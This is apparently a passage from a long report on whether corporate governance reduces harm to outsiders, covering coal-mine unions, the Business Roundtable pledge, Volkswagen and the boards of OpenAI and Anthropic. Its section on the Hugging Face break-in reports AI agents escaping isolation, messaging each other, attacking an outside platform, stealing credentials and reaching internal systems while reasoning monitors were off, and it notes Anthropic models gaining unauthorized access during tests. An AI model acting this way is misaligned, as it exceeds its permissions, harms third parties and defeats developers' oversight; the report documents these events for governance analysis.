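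The best evidence on how worker voice affects deaths comes from American coal mines. The main miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, has a health and safety committee at each mine it represents. Committee members inspect the mine themselves and accompany federal inspectors. Under the union's main contract, they can also shut down a hazardous section of the mine, which no worker director in Germany can do alone.

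Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and nonunion mines using records of 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for each mine's size, age, productivity, location and past penalties, she found that union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and about 65% fewer deaths per hour worked. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, because deaths were rare. In total, 353 miners died in these mines, 75 of them in union mines.

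Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, such as strains that build up over months. Morantz thinks this is because union miners were more likely to report their injuries. A miner who fears losing his job can keep quiet about a sore back, but a death is hard to hide. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s generally found no benefit from unions, or more injuries in union mines, and some of them probably mistook more reporting for more injuries.

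Morantz could not measure the effect of unions by tracking mines that gained or lost one, because only about 6% of the mines changed status, often amid a change of owner or a sharp fall in production. She also lacked data on each mine's workforce, such as miners' age and experience. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, which would make her estimates understate the safety benefit of unions. But operators who neglect safety may be especially good at defeating unions, which would make her estimates overstate it. From 2005 to 2010 the gap in deaths between union and nonunion mines was no longer statistically significant, though by then only 65 of the roughly 900 mines in the comparison had a union.

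Disasters happen at both union and nonunion mines. In 2001 explosions killed 13 men at a union mine in Alabama, and in 2010 an explosion killed 29 at a nonunion mine in West Virginia. A handful of such events can't show whether unionization makes disasters more or less likely.

Changes in state law support Morantz's pattern. *Studies of the Relationships Between Labor Unions, the Labor Environment, and Health* (Wunderly, 2022) used difference-in-differences to study right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that make workers pay union fees and so tend to weaken unions. Between 1992 and 2018, fatal injuries rose slightly after states passed these laws, while reported nonfatal injuries fell, as one would expect if workers with weaker unions faced more danger but reported fewer of their injuries.

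*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) studies a rule that more directly protects people who speak up. American employers can usually fire a worker for any reason, but many state courts have made an exception for firings that violate public policy, such as dismissing someone for claiming compensation after an injury. Workplaces became safer in states that adopted the exception.

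The people protected in all these cases work for the company. People living nearby also benefit when the same failure threatens both groups, such as a boiler explosion, but they gain little from a safer conveyor belt.

### The Business Roundtable's signatories

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, tested the 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders against companies' legal records, using a database of fines above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. They compared the 141 of 181 original signatories that had usable data with 3,961 other listed companies. Because the signatories were unusually large, they gave more weight to comparison companies of similar size, growth, debt and profitability.

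In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than the weighted comparison group to have at least one violation. About 54% of all company-years in the weighted sample had one, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the others. The gap was 10.8 points for environmental violations alone and 14.3 points for labor violations, which include workplace safety. The signatories' carbon emissions were no better than their peers' and sometimes worse. They did not earn more for shareholders either, so they were not sacrificing other people's welfare for higher profit.

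A remaining difference in size could produce much of the gap. Suppose that every site has a 2% chance of a fine each year:

Company with 20 sites: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Company with 40 sites: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Doubling the number of sites adds 22 points, even though no individual site is more dangerous. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they measured size by total assets or number of employees, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fines are also a crude measure of harm, because the median federal penalty for a workplace safety violation is under $10,000 and the agency can't charge more because a worker died.

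The finding on change over time is more reliable, because the number of sites a company has changes little in two years. Signatories did not improve relative to non-signatories between 2018 and 2020, or between 2017–18 and 2020–21. The period is short and includes the pandemic, but nearly all of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards for approval, so there is little reason to expect a delayed effect.

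By contrast, two widely used sets of commercial ratings ranked the signatories above their peers on environmental and social performance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite evidence that such scores reflect how much a company discloses rather than how it behaves. That evidence fits the skeptics' warning that companies would publish more about stakeholders without treating them better, and it casts doubt on any study that uses ratings to show that stakeholder governance works.

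### Duties in Britain and India

Since 2019, large British companies have had to publish an annual statement explaining how their directors considered the interests listed in section 172 of the Companies Act. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting, has criticized many of these statements as boilerplate. Research has focused on their content, and there seems to be no study of whether the companies that publish them became safer or polluted less. The rule applies only above a certain size, so researchers could compare companies on either side of the cutoff, as they have done with worker directors in Germany.

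One lawsuit has tested whether section 172 can be used to challenge external harm. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue the oil company's directors on the company's behalf. It argued that their climate strategy breached their duties, including the one under section 172. The judge refused because directors have to balance many considerations, and a court is badly placed to fault their decision unless no reasonable director could have made it.

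The duty also did not stop Southern Water, a privatized utility on England's south coast, from deliberately releasing sewage into coastal waters and misleading the regulator about it. In 2021 a court fined the company £90 million after it pleaded guilty to 6,971 illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015. Its directors were subject to section 172 throughout that period. One case cannot show whether the duty reduced pollution elsewhere.

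India went further than Britain by adding a spending rule to its stakeholder duty. Section 135 of its Companies Act 2013 requires companies above certain size thresholds to spend 2% of their average profits on social causes. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018) found that companies which had spent less than 2% increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back, so the rule worked partly as a target rather than a minimum.

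India's social spending rule does little for safety. Companies can't count money spent in the normal course of business or only for the benefit of their own employees, so they can count a school in a nearby village but not a stronger storage tank. In May 2020, six years after the law began requiring directors to act in the best interests of the community, styrene vapor escaped from a tank at the LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed about a dozen people, most of them neighbors. An official inquiry blamed poor safety management.

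### Volkswagen

Few large companies have given stakeholders more power than Volkswagen. Workers hold ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, owns about a fifth of the voting shares and appoints two more members. A special law requires two thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the worker directors can block a move on their own. The Porsche and Piëch families control most of the shareholder votes.

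In 2006, Volkswagen engineers found that a new diesel engine for the American market could not meet limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, without compromising its design. They programmed the cars to recognize official tests and run the emission controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2014, and Volkswagen misled regulators for more than a year before admitting the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Steven Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars alone would cause about 59 early deaths.

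Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen (2015), in *The Bug at Volkswagen*, blamed the board's makeup. They argued that the founding families, the workers and the state all had goals other than supervising managers closely. Volkswagen's growth plans promised jobs, which both the worker directors and the state government wanted. In 2014 the company employed nearly 600,000 people to sell about as many vehicles as Toyota sold with about 340,000, although Volkswagen makes more of its own parts.

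Two episodes at Volkswagen support the idea that managers were too close to labor and state representatives. In 2007 and 2008, German courts convicted the company's personnel chief and the head of its works council over nearly €2 million in secret bonuses that managers had paid to the council head. After the emissions scandal broke, the premier of Lower Saxony, who sat on the supervisory board, sent the company a draft of his planned speech to the state parliament about the scandal and accepted some changes. He said he wanted to avoid legal errors and had kept his criticisms.

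But shareholder-run companies cheated in the same way. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that reduced emission controls during highway driving. In 2023 Cummins agreed to pay a further $1.675 billion over devices in hundreds of thousands of pickup-truck engines, without admitting wrongdoing. Cummins is incorporated in Indiana, where the constituency statute explicitly allows directors not to put any one group's interests first. The day before American regulators accused Volkswagen, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million for concealing a faulty ignition switch that its own compensation fund linked to 124 deaths.

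This comparison weakens the claim that worker directors caused the fraud, but it doesn't show whether they made it last longer. It would be better to compare how often carmakers with and without worker directors cheated, but there are too few carmakers, and some that cheated probably haven't been caught. Germany's largest recent accounting fraud, at the payments company Wirecard, happened under a supervisory board with no worker members.

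The case does show that giving employees board seats is not enough to ensure that information reaches the board. Volkswagen admitted in its American plea agreement that some engineers objected to the software in 2006 and that a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. Employees knew about the fraud, and half the supervisory board represented employees, yet there is no public evidence that the worker directors learned of it. If the objecting engineers had been able to stop the work, as a union committee can in a coal mine, or had felt safe going to a regulator, the fraud might have ended before the first car was sold.

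### Liability and safety rules

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Peter Akey and Ian Appel studied a change in who pays for pollution. American law makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. Some federal courts used to hold a parent company responsible if it had the power to control the subsidiary that owned the site. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is generally liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave more protection to some parents but not others.

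Akey and Appel used difference-in-differences to compare the subsidiaries of the two groups. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. These plants spent less on equipment that reduces pollution, and they did not produce more. The companies shifted risk to people outside the firm, and this is the clearest evidence here that a legal rule changed how much harm companies did to their neighbors.

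Rules that make companies look for dangers have also worked. In the 1990s, 14 states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, but did not tell them how much to cut. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares about 31,000 plants inside and outside those states and finds that environmental performance improved measurably at the plants covered. Planning seems to have made managers notice savings they had missed. If so, such rules would be a cheap way to reduce wasteful pollution, but would do little where prevention costs more than it saves.

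*Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates* finds that state rules requiring workplace safety committees significantly reduced the severity rate of injuries in manufacturing from 1992 to 1997. There is much less evidence on board-level safety committees, such as Boeing's. Unlike factory committees, which see the machines firsthand, directors rely on reports about them.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

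Profit-seeking owners can maintain or even improve safety. From the late 1990s, as several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities, using records such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse under the new owners, despite critics' fears that they would cut corners, and on some measures it improved. She found signs that the new owners, many of which ran several reactors, had spread good practices among them.

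Money probably helped. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour. Each day that it stands idle costs

1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

A regulated utility could often pass much of that cost on to its customers, but an owner selling at market prices could not. Problems that force a shutdown also tend to worry safety inspectors, so the owner's interest largely matched the public's. The same was true in the earlier example of the project with frequent plant stoppages, where a board that cared only about insiders still refused the risk.

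The result is limited as evidence about the profit motive. Most of the sellers were shareholder-owned too, so the sales strengthened an existing profit motive rather than introducing one. Federal inspectors work at every plant and can order it to close, and many industries have no comparable oversight. Hausman also could not measure the chance of a meltdown, because none happened. Federal law limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, so the owners' financial incentive to prevent harm stops growing beyond that limit, as it does for any company with limited liability.

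### How far each approach reduced harm

Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions rose 5% to 9% when parent companies became harder to hold responsible. This is the only measured effect on people outside the firm with a clear size. Restoring liability might reduce emissions by a similar amount, but the two changes need not be equal because companies rarely remove equipment once they have it. The state planning rules also reduced pollution. The effects in the coal mines were larger, with about a quarter fewer serious injuries and perhaps two thirds fewer deaths, but they protected employees, who had the power to stop work.

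The Business Roundtable's pledge had no measurable effect. Nobody has tested whether constituency statutes, worker directors, or the British and Indian duties affected accidents or pollution, so an effect is possible. The evidence so far fits the skeptics' prediction that duties without enforcement would leave external harm unchanged, but mostly because it consists of one clear null result and several gaps. Advocates of a narrow duty can point to more successes, but these came from regulators, courts and factory-floor committees, and none came from a director's personal liability.

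Even the biggest of these improvements might be too small for a catastrophic risk. The project in the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 of harm in return for a gain of 20. Cutting that chance by 65%, as much as unions are associated with fewer deaths in the mines, would leave

0.0035 × 10,000 = 35

of expected harm. The project would still be a bad bargain for society, and the company would still want to go ahead.

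## What the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can do, and what they have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given certain people the power to refuse a project like that one even when investors would profit from it. Both companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and both have said that later systems could do enormous harm. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

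How much that power is worth depends on who appoints the directors, what they must weigh, who can overrule them, and what they have done when caution cost money. If a board has never refused its managers something when refusing would cost money, outsiders can't easily tell whether it agrees with them or is unable to stop them.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The research needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investment. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

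OpenAI's cap on investor returns limited the reward for very large gambles, since investors gained nothing from returns above it. But someone who invested $1 billion would reach the cap only at $100 billion, so it had little effect on the appetite for ordinary business risk.

The nonprofit's directors governed the whole organization and chose their own successors, so investors elected none of them. A majority of the directors could not own shares in the subsidiary. The board owed its duty to the mission, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The main legal check on the board came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities.

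### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sat on the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without anyone's consent.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but learned of Altman's firing only shortly before the public did. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

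Altman returned to OpenAI four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The investors and staff who reversed the decision had no formal vote, but they won because the company could not operate without them.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was partly a safety problem, because part-time directors can't oversee safety without reliable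 information from the chief executive.

Fried and Reiter count the episode as one of their two cases in which guardians harmed both the investors and the mission. The decision certainly did harm, but it is weak evidence of how such a board would handle a dangerous product, because the directors gave the staff almost no explanation and nobody had asked them to rule on a particular model. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept the support of more employees.

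### What the 2025 agreements require

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, now worth close to $200 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who opposed the restructuring, goes through each concession.

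The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote for directors. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission.

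For most decisions, the company's directors must balance the same three interests as directors of any other public benefit corporation. On safety and security, however, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. No other duty discussed so far is this strict. In the example with a 1% chance of disaster, a director who must ignore the shareholders' expected gain of 18.8 should reject the project even if she gives strangers' losses only a small weight.

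In practice, directors have more discretion than that. The mission can favor releasing a model, because a powerful model might speed up medicine or make other useful services cheaper. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Directors could treat a release date as a commercial matter, and shareholders' interests would then count again.

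Enforcement depends largely on the attorneys general, who can hold OpenAI to the agreements, and on the foundation's directors. The foundation owns 26% of the company's shares, well above the 2% needed to sue over how the company's directors balance interests. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to decide whether to sue themselves. The agreements therefore required at least two foundation directors to stay off the company's board. The first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, to the foundation's board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

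Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. The committee can require changes to safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal staff group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker.

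### Two requests for delay

In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter testified under oath, and the committee's members owe nothing to investors. His testimony is the best public evidence from either company that a body outside management has delayed a product. The cost of the delays is much harder to estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or why the committee asked for them. A three-day wait for a missing test result would be routine, but holding back a finished model for two months could cost billions of dollars in sales.

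Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members work part-time. At the same trial, when asked whether the nonprofit does safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the committee depends on the company for almost everything it knows, though because the question was about research, it does not prove that he sees no role for the committee.

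### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own, found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Some 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private files. Other agents gained access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

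As far as the public record shows, employees made the important decisions. Agents had been communicating since May. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

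Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. Its power to halt releases could not have helped, because the danger came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee also oversees model development and could in principle have demanded stricter isolation, but only if somebody had told it about the earlier warnings. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing had the same problem when managers did not report bad news to them.

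OpenAI called the break-in a potential "warning shot". In August it announced new safeguards, promised to update the Preparedness Framework and slowed some of its training. It also paused some work on a new model, Astra, which was nearing the framework's highest risk category for hacking. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run. The committee is overseeing the company's investigation, but the pause appears to have been management's decision.

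The critics' complaint about timing seems fair. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025 and promised to add safeguards for models at the highest level of risk before any model reached it. By September the company had placed Astra at that level for hacking without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI credit for pausing but says the company was improvising its protections. It also rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. This point is weaker, because a careless decision can come from poor judgment or poor information as easily as from a wish for profit.

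California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's main public response to the break-in was its August plan for new safeguards, which came before the suit. The suit is against the company rather than its directors, so it does not test whether directors would be held liable for poor oversight. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so about a quarter of any penalty would in effect come out of its endowment.

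### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing describes no rule like OpenAI's for safety decisions, so Anthropic's directors may consider profit when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

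Anthropic's main safeguard is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic says it designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a new trustee.

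The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees' expertise is mostly outside AI safety, though Stubbs and Fontaine have worked on national security, which overlaps with the dangers of advanced AI.

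The trust cannot halt the release of a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees thought a model too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it, or replace the directors they had chosen and hope that the new ones would stop the release. Replacing directors would probably take too long if the release were a week away. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives leave release decisions to the board.

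The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. One of its four seats was vacant in October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, could therefore have decided any vote that split three to three. The trust could have ended this situation at any time by choosing a fourth director.

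### Who can overrule the trust

The filing created two new classes of shares that affect who controls the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It gives them no claim on profits. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

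Employees other than the co-founders hold the second new class, which votes only on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a planned tie-breaker. One of those matters involves one of the trust's four board seats, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic上市在即*, 2026). If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to the employees.

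In an open conflict, the founders would control three seats and the trust another three, and the employees might decide who held the seventh. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, and probably also the more powerful option of leaving.

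Anthropic's trust was originally designed so that a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees, and the size of that majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023, explains why). In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. But loops found no such power in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. Any such power would therefore have had to be in the trust's private agreement.

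The founders' share changes what a supermajority could mean. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that ending the trust took 75% of the general vote:

Needed from ordinary shareholders: (75 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 50%

To reach 75%, the founders would need half the ordinary votes, but the ordinary shareholders could not reach it without the founders even if they all agreed. If the power still works through the general vote, outside investors can no longer use it alone. Fried and Reiter saw that power as the main difference between Anthropic's guardians and OpenAI's, because it made the trustees answerable to somebody. Anthropic's guardians would now answer mostly to its founders.

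The founders have money at stake too. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the public offering price. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company and half of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

### The listing and its pressures

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers. It expects to keep about $117 billion after fees.

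Outside shareholders have little formal influence over the company. According to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes on general matters. A public benefit corporation also has more legal freedom to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Directors of an ordinary company would have had trouble refusing so high an offer even if they distrusted the buyer, he said, but a benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

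Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on its directors than its shareholders can. The company has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, which is less than the commitments due. The cash from the share sale covers the gap for now. But commitments this large give the directors a strong reason to keep releasing better models, even if no investor complains.

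### What Anthropic's trustees and executives have decided

The trust's known decisions are appointments to the board. It chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. All three have long experience at large companies, and Narasimhan works in an industry where a regulator has to approve each product as safe. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, or of its appointees stopping something the executives wanted. The appointees became a majority of the board only recently, so they have had little time to build a record.

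The publicly known decisions that were commercially costly came from the executives. In 2022, before the trust existed, Anthropic's leaders finished an early version of Claude and, by their account, held it back for more safety work, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay may have lost the company the lead in consumer chatbots.

On November 30, 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models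 until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The decision went further than Anthropic's filing had suggested a month earlier. Mowshowitz had read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Still, the effect on the industry looks small. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments during the delay, which does not bind its competitors.

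This estimate covers only the delay's effect on the schedule. If six weeks of security work prevented a theft of the model, or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the benefit could be much larger, though nobody would see it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, after it had mistakenly left them connected to the outside. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident more serious in scope and impact. Anthropic's board, like OpenAI's committee, faces the question of how much it knew beforehand about the weaknesses in the tests.

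Anthropic's six-week delay is the larger publicly known sacrifice, but management appears to have made it voluntarily and could presumably reverse it, so it depends on Amodei continuing to want it. OpenAI's committee has used a formal power to delay releases, though for unknown periods. In principle, it could use that power even if the chief executive objected, but Kolter testified that nobody pushed back, so this has not happened yet.

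### xAI and the freedom to leave

Musk founded the AI company xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it, and the public learned of the change only when CNBC reported on state records in August 2025. The company, now part of Musk's rocket maker SpaceX, has no independent body comparable to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, and its owners were able to drop its stated public purpose when they chose to.

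OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to do the same. A Delaware corporation can drop its benefit status by amending its charter, but the board must propose the amendment and a majority of the shareholder vote must approve it. At Anthropic, the founders' share could supply that majority by itself, but the directors the trust elects could refuse to propose the change, provided the trust has filled its seats. At OpenAI, the foundation would have to approve a change to the mission in writing and notify two attorneys general in advance.

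These obstacles depend on the people who maintain them. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and one expert told Fortune that he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement to make the sale easier. The foundation's approval would come from a board that shares nearly all its members with the company's board. The attorneys general have no such ties, but they are elected, and their successors could value the agreement differently.

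## How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Most of the companies in these studies made loans, cars, coal or chemicals. Their records suggest that a board does little about external harm unless someone with power over the company wants that harm reduced. Some differences between AI developers and those companies make this rule a better guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, and others make it a worse one.

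### Who picks the directors

Shareholders elected the whole board at most of the American companies in the studies, and at least half of it at the German ones. OpenAI's foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and Anthropic's trust elects four of Anthropic's seven. This difference is the best reason to expect more from the two companies than the rule predicts. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that such custom structures "seem more promising than benefit corporations" because the custom structures change who holds power, while a benefit corporation mostly changes what directors are told to consider.

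They also point to a precedent in Denmark, where foundations own many large companies. Researchers have generally found that these companies earn about as much as others while taking somewhat less risk. The evidence on how the companies treat the public is thinner but also favorable.

Fried and Reiter explain why the Danish precedent may not apply to OpenAI. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk funds medical research from the company's profits, so it wants those profits to last. OpenAI's foundation may have to give up profits to fulfil its mission. Danish experience therefore shows that a company can do well when shareholders don't choose its board, but it provides little evidence about whether a foundation would refuse a lucrative product for the public's sake.

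*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds that these companies do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as owners. Most of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have little distance from its managers. Anthropic's trustees have more, but they serve one-year terms, and only one of the original five remains. Investors also keep some influence at OpenAI. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors within 12 months, although the foundation would choose their replacements.

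### What the staff own

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how takeover bids can lead a publicly traded company to act less ethically, which they call "amoral drift". In their example, a bidder offers a high price because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards foresee such a bid and pollute first to keep control.

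*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own shares and also provide something the company cannot do without. Young companies short of cash pay their staff partly in shares, which gives employees a reason to favor gambles that an ordinary worker would fear. Skilled AI developers also have less to fear from a failure, because other companies are eager to hire them.

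The project with a 1% chance of disaster shows how much difference shares make. It was worth 18.8 to shareholders, while workers stood to lose 50 in wages and skills if the firm failed:

Staff with wages only: −0.01 × 50 = −0.5

Staff who also own a fifth of the shares: 0.2 × 18.8 − 0.5 = +3.26

German worker directors protected jobs and pensions because the people who elected them lived on wages. At an AI company, employee votes might instead add support for risk, because staff gain from the project once they own more than about 2.7% of the firm (0.5 ÷ 18.8). This difference strengthens the pessimistic rule.

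The evidence that shares changed anyone's behavior comes mostly from the week in 2023 when OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in a sale of employee shares that closed a few months later, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, some investors had considered marking its shares down to zero. The staff had a strong financial motive, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry that the directors would not explain themselves. The chapter describes its account as speculation.

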